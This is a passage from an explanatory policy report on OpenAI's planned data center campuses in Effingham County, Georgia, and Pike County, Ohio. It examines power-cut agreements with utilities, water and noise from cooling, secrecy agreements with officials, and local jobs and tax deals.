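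For OpenAI, an earlier start could easily be worth the interruptions. If Georgia Power cut the 1,000 megawatts for 100 hours a year over 25 years, OpenAI would lose 2,500 hours of computing on that part of the campus. Opening that part four months earlier would add about 2,900 hours.

### The Duke University study

Data centers could add as much as 65 gigawatts of US demand through 2029, according to forecasts cited in *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They calculated how much new demand the existing power system could serve if the new customers accepted brief cuts in power.

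The researchers took several years of hourly demand data from 22 regions, which together account for about 95 percent of the national peak. They added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the region's seasonal peak, they cut the new load by the excess.

| Share of the new customers' yearly energy that they give up | New demand the system could serve |
|---|---|
| 0.25 percent | 76 gigawatts |
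| 0.5 percent | 98 gigawatts |
| 1 percent | 126 gigawatts |

Giving up 0.5 percent of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down for 44 hours. Most cuts in the study were partial, so they were spread over more hours than that. They lasted about two hours on average. With cuts on that scale, the territory of Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, could take on about 8 gigawatts of new demand.

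These figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The calculation leaves out the limits of transmission lines and the time power plants need to start up, so a region may have enough plants for a new campus but no way to deliver the power. It also assumes that each region can reliably meet its existing peak, which is doubtful in PJM, where the July auction fell short of the reliability target. Other large customers may also need the same spare capacity. Georgia Power has signed contracts with six besides OpenAI, and some of them may need power in the same hours.

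The study also assumes far more flexibility than OpenAI has agreed to. In its model, the new customers shut down completely at the busiest hour of the year. Georgia Power can cut less than a third of OpenAI's supply, so it still needs enough plants to supply the other 2,200 megawatts at that hour.

### What the Georgia agreement leaves unsaid

The agreement runs for 25 years, and Georgia Power (2026) calls it one of the country's largest demand response commitments by a single facility. The utility can reduce power deliveries "during certain times" to keep the grid stable, which it says will let it build fewer plants for future growth.

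Georgia Power's announcement does not specify how many hours a year the utility can make these cuts, how long each can last, how much notice it must give or what OpenAI receives in return. The contract presumably covers these points, but Georgia Power filed it with the Georgia Public Service Commission as a trade secret "in its entirety". The utility agreed to release a summary by early September, though Kann and Swartz wrote that it was unclear how detailed such summaries would be. In a letter to the commission, NRDC (2026) and two other environmental groups had asked for public release of the full terms on cutting power.

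Without those terms, outsiders can't tell how many power plants the agreement replaces. In the earlier example, the utility needed its extra plants for 80 hours. If it could cut a customer's power for only 40 hours, it would still need those plants, or some other supply, for the other 40. Requiring a day's notice would help OpenAI plan its work, but the utility then couldn't cut the power in time when a plant fails unexpectedly.

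Georgia Power has a fair argument for keeping the price secret, since its next large customer would use the figure in negotiations. The case for hiding the number of hours is much weaker. In a joint statement with the staff of the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026), the utility promised twice-yearly public reports with an "operational update" on its data center customers. Those reports could still show how often it has cut OpenAI's power.

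### Ways to give up 1,000 megawatts

A campus can do less computing, send work elsewhere, or run on power it has stored or generates itself. The table gives rough costs for a cut of 1,000 megawatts lasting four hours. These are based on assumptions that the affected computers cost $30 billion and last five years, batteries cost $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage, and diesel costs $5 a gallon.

| Method | Cost | Pollution |
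|---|---|---|
| Pause computing | $2.7 million of idle computers | None on site |
| Move work to another site | Spare computers there | Depends on that region's power plants |
| Batteries | $1 billion to install | None on site, but charging wastes some energy |
| Diesel generators | $1.4 million in fuel, if the campus already has them | About 2,900 metric tons of carbon dioxide, plus nitrogen oxides and soot |

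Training new models is the work best suited to pausing. Developers regularly save a model's progress during training, so they can stop and resume with little lost work. They can also slow the chips down, which usually reduces power use more than speed. But people using ChatGPT expect an answer within seconds, and they may use it most on hot weekday afternoons, when the grid is short. How much OpenAI can pause therefore depends on how much of the campus is training models at the time.

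Pausing would cost OpenAI about $685,000 an hour, or about $68 million for 100 hours a year. Beyond 146 hours, it would cost more than the $100 million a year that customers paid for the extra plants in the example. Pausing therefore makes economic sense for rare peaks, but it is an expensive substitute for a plant that would run every week.

OpenAI could send users' requests to another data center if it had idle chips. A large training run is harder to move because it needs a lot of data and tens of thousands of chips working closely together. A heat wave can also strain the grid at both sites at once.

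Batteries let the computers keep working, and $1 billion is only 5 percent of the $20 billion that Kann and Swartz report for the campus, or about 3 percent of the $30 billion in other accounts. But batteries on this scale usually store about four hours of power and have to recharge before the next cut. They would work well for a single hot evening but might not be enough for a cold spell lasting several days.

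Diesel generators are the usual backup for data centers, according to *Project Camellia Raises Environmental Concerns in Effingham County*, a guest column by Scott, a local conservationist. They look cheap because companies already buy them for blackouts, but their main drawback is pollution. Engines that barely meet the older federal standard could release up to 26 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel during the four-hour cut. Newer engines with exhaust treatment would release about 3 metric tons of nitrogen oxides. Federal rules also limit how long owners can run emergency generators outside emergencies, so using them for routine cuts could require a stricter permit.

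Amazon plans to install 592 diesel generators for emergencies at a site in North Carolina, S&P Global reports. The utility Duke Energy will run another 57 there for less than a year, until the site's grid connection is ready. Environmental groups want regulators to treat them all as one major source of pollution, which would bring a more thorough review than separate minor permits.

Some campuses have their own power plants. The developers of OpenAI's Abilene campus have built 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators and want to add 41 turbines and 18 generators, according to the Texas Tribune. Under the permits, the expanded site could emit more greenhouse gas a year than nearly 2 million cars, though actual emissions are usually lower than permits allow. Gas turbines can reduce what a campus takes from the grid at any hour, but running them more also causes more pollution.

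In Georgia, OpenAI promises to reduce the campus's "power consumption" before high demand affects residents. A literal reading rules out switching to diesel generators instead, because the campus would consume as much power as before. But Georgia Power at one point describes the cut as a reduction in the energy it delivers, which would allow diesel. The planned Georgia Community Compact could resolve this ambiguity by limiting how many hours the generators can run.

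### Field tests and contracts

In 2025, the startup Emerald AI worked with Oracle and Nvidia to cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster in Phoenix by 25 percent for three hours. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected the rest. The test used typical AI work in a real data center, so it is good evidence that the basic method works.

The test was also very small. Even at 1,400 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the cluster would have used less than 400 kilowatts, and the cut would have been about 90 kilowatts. OpenAI's commitment is about 11,000 times as large. Software can manage many more chips this way, but a sudden drop of 1,000 megawatts can disturb the grid, so the operator and the utility would have to coordinate how fast the campus reduced its power use and how fast it raised it again. A three-hour test also can't show whether a company would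 make these cuts year after year while paying customers were waiting.

Contracts are now much larger than that test. Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*, reports that Google has included a total of 1 gigawatt of demand response in long-term contracts with several utilities. Google can limit or postpone some of its machine-learning work when a utility needs power. OpenAI has promised the same amount at one campus. Utilities are evidently willing to plan around such promises, but the contract total doesn't show how much companies have actually cut their power use. OpenAI can't demonstrate any cuts in Georgia before the first power arrives in 2028.

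### What flexibility does for bills

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which often criticizes Georgia Power, argued in testimony to state regulators that flexible customers can help minimize the cost of serving large new loads. Whether households share the savings depends on how many plants the utility builds and how it divides their cost among customers.

NRDC notes that Georgia divides the cost of power plants according to demand at the twelve monthly peaks. As with transmission charges, a campus that cuts its use at those times reduces its share of the cost. This is easiest to see in the earlier example, where existing plants cost $100,000 a year per megawatt of peak demand, new ones cost twice as much, and the campus pays the average cost.

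| Case | New plants | Campus pays per year | Increase for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus never cuts its use | 3,200 megawatts | $373 million | $267 million |
| Campus cuts 1,000 megawatts at every monthly peak, and the utility builds less | 2,200 megawatts | $247 million | $193 million |
| Campus makes the same cuts, but the utility builds as much as before | 3,200 megawatts | $271 million | $369 million |

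Flexibility helps other customers in the second case but leaves them worse off in the third, because the campus avoids part of the cost of plants that the utility built anyway. A high enough minimum bill would prevent this. A discount for OpenAI would reduce the benefit to other customers. If the cuts saved $100 million a year and Georgia Power gave OpenAI $80 million of that, $20 million would remain for everyone else.

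The third case is a real possibility, because regulators approved nearly 10 gigawatts of new plants for Georgia Power before the utility announced its agreement with OpenAI. The flexibility could still save money if it spares the utility from building another plant. Under the joint statement, Georgia Power's promise to put $15 a month of downward pressure on household bills rests on a minimum forecast of revenue from large customers, not on cutting OpenAI's power. The promise also depends on regulators approving enough contracts to cover the new plants.

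Flexibility also does little to reduce the total energy a campus uses in a year. If the Georgia campus averages 90 percent of its maximum demand, it will use about 25 million megawatt-hours a year. Cutting 1,000 megawatts for 100 hours would save 100,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.4 percent, and OpenAI might use some of that later to catch up on postponed work. The utility still has to supply the rest, and much of it may come from gas. Scott reports that Georgia Power plans to add 1.6 gigawatts of gas generation at Plant McIntosh to meet demand from data centers, and cites an estimate that the expansion could emit 5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

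The same limit applies in PJM. If the grid operator can rely on a campus to cut its use at the peak, it can buy less capacity at auction, which should hold down capacity prices for everyone. But the campus would still add to demand for energy in almost every other hour, and so raise the energy prices other customers pay.

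## What do the promises on water, noise and secrecy require?

A data center's cooling system largely determines how much water the site uses and how much noise it makes. In the compact, OpenAI promises a water plan for each campus, a preference for cooling that uses little water, and published figures on water and noise. Residents can use that information to change a project only if they hear about it in time, which depends partly on OpenAI's promise to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials.

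### Two ways to remove heat

In evaporative cooling, water picks up heat from the building and flows to a cooling tower outside, where it trickles down while fans pull air up past it. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the cooled water goes back inside. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat evaporates about 1.5 liters. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator also has to drain some and add fresh water.

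A commonly cited average for data centers is 1.8 liters for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. At that rate, a 100-megawatt computing load running all year uses

100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 1.8 liters = about 1.6 billion liters.

That is 1.1 million gallons a day, the amount 3,800 homes would use at 300 gallons each. Cooling towers evaporate the most water in hot weather, when a town's own demand is highest and its reservoirs may be low.

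Closed-loop cooling circulates the same liquid through sealed pipes, often past metal plates attached to the chips. The liquid carries the heat to outdoor radiators, where fans blow air across the pipes. The operator fills the loop once and then only tops it up. However, a sealed loop can also pass its heat to an outdoor tower that evaporates water, and some developers might still call that system closed-loop. Residents should therefore ask how the heat leaves the site.

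Saving water this way can take more electricity. On a dry 100°F afternoon, evaporation can cool water to nearly 70°F, while a radiator can't cool anything below the temperature of the air. If the computers need liquid colder than the air, the operator has to run chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. The extra demand comes on hot afternoons, when the grid is most likely to be short of power. The extra electricity use is shrinking because some newer AI servers can use liquid as warm as 113°F. It is also smaller in humid places such as coastal Georgia, where evaporation cools less effectively.

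### Water used at power plants

Most gas, coal and nuclear plants also use water for cooling. A modern gas plant with cooling towers uses roughly 0.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, and a coal or nuclear plant about 2.5. Wind and solar farms use almost none. Suppose the 100-megawatt computing load needs 110 megawatts in total with evaporative cooling, or 120 with a closed loop and radiators, all supplied by gas plants.

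| Water used per year | Evaporative cooling | Closed loop with radiators |
|---|---|---|
| At the data center | 1.58 billion liters | Almost none |
| At gas plants | 0.77 billion liters | 0.84 billion liters |
| Total | 2.35 billion liters | 0.84 billion liters |

The closed loop saves a lot of water overall, even though the power plants use slightly more. But OpenAI promises to publish only "site-level" water use, so its report for the second data center would leave out nearly all the water in the table, about 2.6 billion liters with coal or nuclear power.

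Residents can estimate the missing part, the water used to generate electricity, because OpenAI also promises to publish how much electricity each site uses. If gas plants with cooling towers produced the 25 million megawatt-hours that Project Camellia could use in a year, they would need about 20 billion liters of water. Much of it would come from elsewhere, but Georgia Power also plans to add gas generation at Plant McIntosh, in the same county as the project.

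### Does Abilene's data center use so little water?

In its January plan, OpenAI says that all its Stargate campuses use closed-loop or low-water designs. Its main evidence is a statement it attributes to Weldon Hurt, the mayor of Abilene, Texas, that the site there will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. The plan doesn't give a figure for either the site or the city.

Abilene has about 130,000 residents. As a rough estimate, if the city uses 150 gallons a day per resident, including business use, it needs about 20 million gallons a day. Half a day's supply is 10 million gallons, enough for about 90 homes for a year. Cooling 1,000 megawatts of computers by evaporation would use 4.2 billion gallons a year, or about seven months of the city's supply. The mayor's statement can be true only if the site evaporates almost no water, which is plausible with sealed loops and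 radiators.

The statement is a forecast, though, and it may not include the water that first fills the loops, or any that the site's gas turbines use to reduce pollution or cool the air they take in. A year of meter readings from the site, along with the city's average daily use, would show whether the statement is accurate. OpenAI doesn't have to publish those readings, because the compact doesn't cover Abilene.

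Saline Township, Michigan, is also on OpenAI's list of low-water sites, but residents have complained about the risk to their water supply, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*. A description of the cooling system is unlikely to reassure them without a figure for water use that they can compare with what their wells or pipes can provide.

Residents near a campus the compact covers could compare the water use OpenAI reports each year with the forecast in the water plan, if the plan contains one. They could also ask the local water utility for its meter readings. A good plan would state the most water the campus will take in a single day, since a yearly total doesn't show heavy use in August. It would also specify whether the water comes from the drinking supply, a private well or treated wastewater.

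### Measuring noise

Most of a data center's noise comes from the fans and chillers that remove heat. Transformers, backup generators and, at some sites, gas turbines add to it. A 10-decibel increase in noise means ten times the sound power, but people hear it as roughly twice as loud.

Before a campus opens, an independent consultant can measure the existing noise near the closest homes for several days and nights. The consultant can then use manufacturers' figures for each machine to predict how much noise the campus will add. Once the equipment is running, the consultant can measure again at the same spots to check the prediction.

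Many local noise limits use A-weighted decibels, which give less weight to low-pitched sound because people hear it less well. The reduction is large enough that a loud hum can meet a strict limit.

| Sound at 70 decibels | A-weighted level |
|---|---|
| 63 hertz, a deep hum like that of a large fan | 44 |
| 125 hertz, close to the hum of a transformer | 54 |
| 1,000 hertz, within the range of speech | 70 |

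The deep hum would easily meet a nighttime limit of 50 A-weighted decibels, but it would measure 69 in C-weighted decibels, which barely discount low sounds. Walls and windows also block low-pitched sound poorly, so people may notice the hum most in a quiet bedroom. A study that gives only A-weighted results could therefore find no violation at a house where the hum keeps someone awake.

Noise also depends on the weather, because cooling fans run faster when it is hot. Fans at 80 percent of full speed are about 5 decibels quieter than at full speed, so a test on a cool March day can understate the noise on a hot July night. Closed-loop cooling systems may also need more or faster fans than evaporative ones, so a campus that saves water could be louder.

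In a statement reprinted by Slashdot, OpenAI promises independent studies only "before operations begin and annually afterward". The first study could therefore appear after the buildings are finished, when moving the fans would be very expensive. A local compact could require a noise projection before construction.

Yearly studies are still useful without a binding limit. A campus like the one in Georgia will open in stages, and doubling the amount of similar equipment adds about 3 decibels. The studies would show that change. The county could use them to enforce its own noise rule, if it has one, and neighbors could use them in a lawsuit. Residents can judge a study by checking where and when the consultant measured, how heavily the campus was being used, and whether the results include low-pitched sound.

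Effingham County residents have had much weaker evidence so far. OpenAI flew local officials to Abilene, where they walked through an inactive data center. County manager Tim Callanan recalled that "you didn't have to yell in order to hear each other", according to The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances* (2026). But an inactive data center has little heat to remove, and the loudest equipment is usually outside. And people can talk comfortably at 60 decibels, which is louder than many towns allow at night.

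### How secret negotiations work

A developer usually approaches local officials long before it applies for a permit. It may ask them to sign an agreement not to reveal its name or plans, and it often works through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Residents may not learn which company is coming until just before the vote on the project, or after it.

Non-disclosure agreements hid a technology company's talks with several local and state officials about a data center in Boyce, Louisiana, according to *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (Hawkins, 2026). The project surprised residents, and Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy, was among those who objected to the secrecy. By July, however, the site was already under construction.

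OpenAI's Georgia campus also began in secret. In the fall of 2025, Georgia Power told Effingham County officials that a large technology company was looking for a site. The utility then brokered about nine months of private talks, according to WABE's *Anatomy of a secret Coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026). During the final months, county officials repeatedly told residents that they were not actively seeking a data center. This may have been literally true, since Georgia Power was leading the search. The county's development authority signed a 26-page memorandum with Octans GA LLC, an OpenAI affiliate that does not carry the company's name. The Current GA's *Anatomy of a secret Coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) bases this account on more than 150 pages of records. Its reporters had to file 12 requests to get them, and officials still had not answered some of those requests in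 August.

OpenAI announced the project on July 22, the day after a county vote. One resident asked why people "didn't hear a peep about this until it was already done", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI in Georgia* (2026). The next day, 300 people protested, as The Current GA's *OpenAI data center project sparks outrage among Effingham County residents* (2026) reports. Their concerns included noise, light and traffic.

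A company can use a broker and an unfamiliar subsidiary without asking anyone to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI could keep its new promise and still surprise a county in much the same way. Its separate promise to involve residents early would do more to prevent this.

### What OpenAI can still keep secret

OpenAI says it "will not use" non-disclosure agreements with public officials, so it should not offer one even to an official who is willing to sign. But it allows "narrow protections" for legitimate security information, trade secrets, and proprietary or competitively sensitive information.

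The security exception is easy to defend, because a town doesn't need to publish the positions of cameras or the layout of a substation. Trade secrets have a legal definition, which generally requires that the information be valuable because it is secret and that its owner try to keep it secret. A court can test whether information meets that definition. "Proprietary" and "competitively sensitive" are much looser terms that could cover the price of land, the construction schedule, the number of chips, or the name of a partner. OpenAI also doesn't specify who decides whether something qualifies.

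Even water use can fall under such an exception. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from a newspaper, arguing that it was a trade secret. The figures, which the city released the next year, showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. OpenAI's promise to publish each site's water and electricity use should prevent a repeat once a campus is running. But the promise may not cover forecasts made before construction, when residents would need them most.

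OpenAI justifies the exceptions mainly by calling them narrow and the security information "legitimate". Other developers have given fuller reasons. They want to protect tenants' identities, financing terms and engineering designs, according to *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026). They also argue that secrecy helps them avoid breaking insider trading rules, according to *Many talks between data center developers and local governments* (Tom's Hardware). An official who knew that a listed company was about to sign a huge contract could profit by buying its shares.

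These are reasonable arguments for keeping some facts private for a while. A landowner who learns that OpenAI wants a field will probably ask for more money. But the concern about land prices ends when the company buys the land, and the concern about share trading ends when it announces the deal. Neither concern justifies withholding a noise forecast. In *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, the advocacy group Public Citizen calls for states to limit these agreements by law, but a local compact could give each exception an end date without waiting for a state law.

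The promise also covers only public officials, so OpenAI can still ask landowners, contractors and utilities to keep its plans private. The promise doesn't make OpenAI's contract with Georgia Power public either.

To check this promise, residents can ask their local government for any confidentiality agreements officials have signed and a list of the documents it is withholding, with the reason for each. They can also request emails and calendars that show when officials first discussed the project, and compare that date with the date of the first public notice.

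## What would a host community gain in jobs and money?

The counties that will host OpenAI's two largest planned campuses expect far more from tax payments than from the company's grants. Effingham County, Georgia, expects about $870 million over 15 years, compared with $80 million in grants. Pike County, Ohio, is negotiating payments of $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion over about 15 years. In return, each county would give up a large amount of ordinary tax revenue. OpenAI has committed to 400 permanent jobs in Georgia and forecasts 2,500 in Ohio, fewer than the size of the campuses might suggest.

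### School meals and childcare

When OpenAI announced the compact, it cited one grant in each county. In Effingham County, it is paying $4.8 million to provide school breakfasts and lunches to about 14,000 students, or $343 each. The free meals began on September 8 and end with the 2026–27 school year, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Will Pay $4.8M for Effingham School Meals*. Hank Evans, who leads OpenAI's community engagement, said residents and local groups had consistently told the company to take care of children. Yancy Ford, the school superintendent, said school officials then suggested meals. OpenAI is now asking residents to rank priorities for parks and recreation, and local nonprofits can apply for later grants.

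Kim Dennis, the United Way's area director, estimated that a family could save more than $1,000 per child over the year, at $6 a day for both meals. At that price, $4.8 million buys 800,000 days of meals, which would cover roughly a third of the students each school day. That may be enough, because many students don't eat at school every day and federal programs already pay for many low-income children's meals. The families who gain most are probably those who earn slightly too much to qualify for that help.

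The grant is the first major spending from OpenAI's $80 million community fund. Paying for meals every year would use up the fund in under 17 years, while the campus's power agreement lasts 25 years. The Current GA reports that OpenAI first offered $20 million and raised the amount shortly before the deal. OpenAI's memorandum with the county's development authority does not include the $80 million, so the commitment is backed by OpenAI's public statements and a promised audit.

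OpenAI and SB Energy have committed $6 million to childcare in Pike County, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes does not report how long the money will last or who chose childcare. If full-time care costs $10,000 a year, $6 million would pay for 600 children for one year, or 30 children for the 20 years of OpenAI's lease. SB Energy says the two companies' community fund in the county totals $80 million. It is unclear whether that total includes the $6 million.

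OpenAI also counts $84 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool, toward "more than $160 million in benefits" for Pike County and Ohio residents. The credits come to $100 for each of about 844,000 students across the state, so few will go to people near the campus. Because the credits are for OpenAI's own product, they probably cost the company less than their face value, and any that students don't use cost it nothing.

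### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

OpenAI expects the Ohio project to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 long-term operating jobs. The 35,000 could be either the peak workforce or the total number of people who will work on construction over the six years. Pike County has only about 27,000 residents, so most construction workers will have to come from elsewhere.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that the 2,500 permanent jobs would pay an average of $80,000 a year, or $200 million in total, according to Seetharaman. Two weeks later, a summary of proposed terms from Pike County (2026) gave the developer's estimate as about $110,000, or $275 million in total. The estimates may differ because one includes benefits or assumes a different mix of jobs. Either total would be a large addition to a small Appalachian county's income, although some of the employees will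 commute from neighboring counties and spend much of their pay there.

The forecast of 2,500 jobs is plausible if SB Energy builds the whole campus. That averages 147 people for each of the 17 planned buildings, including the technicians, electricians, guards and cleaners needed around the clock. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's research commission, found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center had about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, but the Ohio buildings would be much larger. At the same ratio of jobs to megawatts, the first 800 megawatts of computers would bring only about 250 jobs. The rest depend on power plants and financing that are not yet in place.

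| Campus | Permanent jobs | Planned power | Jobs per 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pike County, forecast | 2,500 | About 10,000 megawatts | 25 |
| Effingham County, OpenAI's commitment | 400 | 3,200 megawatts | 13 |
| Effingham County, local leaders' highest forecast | 1,000 | 3,200 megawatts | 31 |

OpenAI has committed to 80 jobs in each of five construction phases in Effingham County, The Current GA reports. County leaders quoted in the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center in Effingham County* forecast up to 1,000 jobs. The lower number is safer for residents to plan around, since it is the one OpenAI has agreed to.

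Existing data centers employ far more people per megawatt. Ohio's data centers had 17,300 permanent direct employees in 2024, according to WOUB. At the Pike County ratio, that many people could run 69 gigawatts, many times what Ohio has. Older data centers are smaller and often serve many separate customers, while a campus for one AI company has long rows of nearly identical machines. Past employment figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many people an AI campus will hire.

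Abilene would be a better guide because it is OpenAI's first campus to operate at scale, but OpenAI says only that the site is "supporting thousands of jobs", which could include construction workers and suppliers. A count of Abilene's permanent workers, along with the megawatts in use there, would be the best available test of the Ohio forecast.

Local people will not automatically get these jobs. OpenAI says it and SB Energy will work to prioritize local workers, and Ohio has awarded $495,000 toward a center in Piketon to connect job seekers with openings, as reported in The Highland County Press' *ODJFS invests $495K in new Piketon Recruitment and Career Center*. A yearly hiring report would be more useful if it counted employees who lived in the county before the project began.

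### How much work does replacing the hardware create?

Lehane's argument that replacing hardware every three to five years will keep people in work is partly right. If the Ohio campus replaced 8,000 megawatts of computers every four years, it would install 2,000 megawatts a year. At 130 kilowatts per rack of servers, that is about 15,400 racks a year. If a crew of five needed two days to remove an old rack and install and test its replacement, the work would employ about 670 people full time.

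That would be valuable in Pike County, but it is about 2 percent of the 35,000 construction jobs. Most of those workers will pour concrete, lay pipe and install electrical equipment that should last for decades. The estimate would also fall if each new rack held more computing power, as new racks have in recent years, or if OpenAI kept its chips longer. Some of the installers may already be among the 2,500, and others could be part of the manufacturer's traveling crews.

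Replacing the computers could matter more for tax revenue than for jobs. Georgia counties tax business equipment as property, and a five-year-old server is worth very little, so OpenAI would pay more tax after installing new machines. Ohio no longer taxes most business equipment this way, so Pike County would gain mainly from sales tax on the new machines, unless the state exempts them.

### Effingham County's half-price tax bill

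A property tax bill is a local rate multiplied by the taxable value of land, buildings and, in some states, equipment. To attract a company, a government can offer an abatement, which reduces that bill for a set number of years. The company often makes a negotiated payment instead, known as a payment in lieu of taxes, or PILOT.

Effingham County will charge OpenAI half the normal tax on its buildings and equipment for 15 years, at 2026 rates, according to The Current GA. That would bring in an estimated $870 million, or an average of $58 million a year. Georgia Power, the county's largest taxpayer in 2025, paid $7 million that year. County leaders say the new money could let them eliminate the county's property tax on residents' primary homes. Renters would benefit only if landlords passed on some of the gain or public services improved.

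The discount is half, so the county is also waiving about $870 million. OpenAI's $80 million community fund equals about 9 percent of that, and the meals grant about half a percent. If OpenAI creates only the 400 jobs it has committed to, the discount comes to nearly $2.2 million per job.

The revenue estimate is uncertain because it depends on what the campus is worth each year. OpenAI can hire its own appraiser, subject to the county's approval. Fixing the tax rates at their 2026 level protects OpenAI if the county raises them later. It also protects the county's income from the campus if the county cuts taxes for everyone else.

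Part of the benefit comes at the expense of the rest of Georgia. The state gives extra money to school districts with little taxable property per student. The agreement keeps OpenAI's campus off the official list of taxable property, so Effingham's schools can collect their share of the company's payments without losing this grant. That helped persuade Ford, who had been skeptical. The arrangement is good for the county's students, but the state will keep paying the district extra money without counting the $20 billion campus.

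Residents had little say in the arrangement. The development authority approved it unanimously at a meeting on July 21, a date OpenAI chose. The authority had emailed notice of the meeting to seven people three business days earlier. Three OpenAI representatives attended, but no one from the general public did. Brandt Herndon, who runs the authority, says its meetings comply with state law and that the project is in the county's best interests.

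### What Pike County is negotiating

Pike County's proposed deal is with SB Energy, which will own the campus. Its main payments are:

| Payment | Amount | Tax break or condition |
|---|---|---|
| PILOT | $1.5 billion | No property tax on each building for 15 years |
| Upfront payments | $300 million | No sales tax on construction materials |
| Sales tax guarantee | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion | Secures some county revenue if Ohio exempts the campus from sales tax |
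| Project coordination | Up to $6 million | Documented local costs that the project causes |

These totals assume that SB Energy builds all 17 data centers. It would owe $120 million of the PILOT even if no building operated, but most of the rest would come due as each building opened. If only two opened, the county and its schools, towns and foundation would receive roughly $560 million to $650 million over 15 years. The exemptions do not apply to the power plants and transmission facilities beside the campus, which could bring in more tax revenue.

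The property tax exemption is harder to value than Effingham's discount. The $1.5 billion averages $5.9 million per building per year. If the normal tax were 1.5 percent of a building's value, $5.9 million would be the full tax on a building worth about $390 million. Each of these buildings would hold equipment drawing nearly 600 megawatts and could easily be worth more than $390 million. How much more depends on whether an assessor counts the wiring and cooling as part of the building.

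The sales tax exemptions could be worth even more. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* cites a New York Times report that the whole project could cost as much as $500 billion. If $300 billion of that paid for computers, each percentage point of sales tax would raise $3 billion, and more each time the computers were replaced. The guarantee of up to $2.25 billion looks small compared with what a full county tax might raise. But Ohio, not the county, decides whether to grant the data center exemption, and without a guarantee the county could receive nothing from those sales.

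Like Effingham's school arrangement, the upfront payments shift some of the cost to the state. A new county port authority would exempt the construction materials from sales tax, most of which normally goes to Ohio. At the state rate of 5.75 percent, the exemption would cost Ohio $575 million on $10 billion of materials. Pike County and its local bodies would collect $300 million for approving it.

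Commissioners approved the nonbinding terms on November 18. Salley (2026) reports in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that the final draft was ready only at 1:30 that morning, and that the presiding commissioner said the board was seeing the whole document for the first time. John Oberle, the county's outside lawyer, said no money would arrive until the two sides signed a definitive agreement.

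WKKJ's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026) reports that about 100 people filled a public meeting on the terms six days later. Oberle told them that "nothing has been decided." Salley's *Do our lives not matter?* (2026) reports that residents talked about contaminated land, relatives lost to cancer, letters from land buyers, water and noise. The site once enriched uranium, so some of these fears long predate the data center. A larger payment would not address them unless the county spent it on testing, cleanup or health care.

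### The two deals compared

| | Effingham County | Pike County |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to local bodies | About $870 million | $3.3 billion to $4.1 billion if fully built |
| Payments per megawatt | About $270,000 | $330,000 to $410,000 |
| Community fund | $80 million | $80 million |
| Fund as a share of payments | 9 percent | About 2 percent |
| Legal status | Signed memorandum | Non-binding terms |

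Officials at the November 18 meeting called Pike County's package the largest of its kind in the country. Its payments per megawatt are only about 20 to 50 percent higher than Effingham's, so much of the difference between the two packages comes from the size of the campus. Still, the negotiations appear to have helped, since in August OpenAI put the Ohio project's total state and local taxes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, well below what the county alone is now seeking.

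### Would the companies have come anyway?

A tax break costs a county money only if the company would have come without it, in which case the county loses the full discount. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed research on American business incentives in 2018 and concluded that they typically change the decisions of 2 to 25 percent of the companies that receive them. Data centers may respond more strongly, because they can serve customers from many places. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit agency, estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment by data centers using the state's sales tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

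Effingham County could grant the discount and collect a certain $870 million, or refuse it and have a chance at the full $1.74 billion. On revenue alone, the discount makes sense only if OpenAI was more than 50 percent likely to leave without it. If the likelihood was 25 percent, the discount costs the county an expected $435 million, and if it was 90 percent, the county gains an expected $696 million.

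OpenAI needed 3.2 gigawatts of power and a large industrial site, which few places can offer. That gave Effingham County some bargaining power, but Georgia Power was promoting data centers to other counties too. Ohio counties also compete. Scioto County, next to Pike, has considered a 75 percent abatement for a $1 billion data center, with payments of $500,000 a year, according to *500,000 Square Feet Data Center Development Targeted for Scioto County, Ohio* (Oladimeji, 2026). If a discount only moves a campus between counties, the state as a whole gains nothing from it.

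Economic output is also a poor measure of what residents gain. Sean O'Leary, a researcher at the left-leaning Ohio River Valley Institute, told WOUB that output soared in eight southeast Ohio counties as they produced more natural gas, yet the counties remained among the country's poorest. A data center could likewise raise local output without making residents much better off, because most of its income goes to chipmakers, lenders and shareholders elsewhere.

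The best argument for hosting a data center that creates few local jobs is that local governments can tax it while spending little to serve it. A data center adds few students to local schools, needs little policing, and, with a few hundred employees, creates less traffic than a warehouse district. JLARC found that data centers supplied up to 31 percent of local revenue in the Virginia localities it studied. A county that receives that much can improve its schools or cut taxes even if the data center hires few residents.

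This argument is weaker during construction. Oberle expects 25,000 to 30,000 construction workers in Pike County, who will need housing, roads and emergency services. The $6 million coordination fund comes to at most $240 per worker. SB Energy would make separate commitments on roads, water, sewers and emergency response. The early PILOT payments would also help, but $110 million of that money is due between September 2027 and September 2029, and the developer expects construction to begin in 2026.

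## What does the Compute Campus Policy Blueprint ask governments to do?

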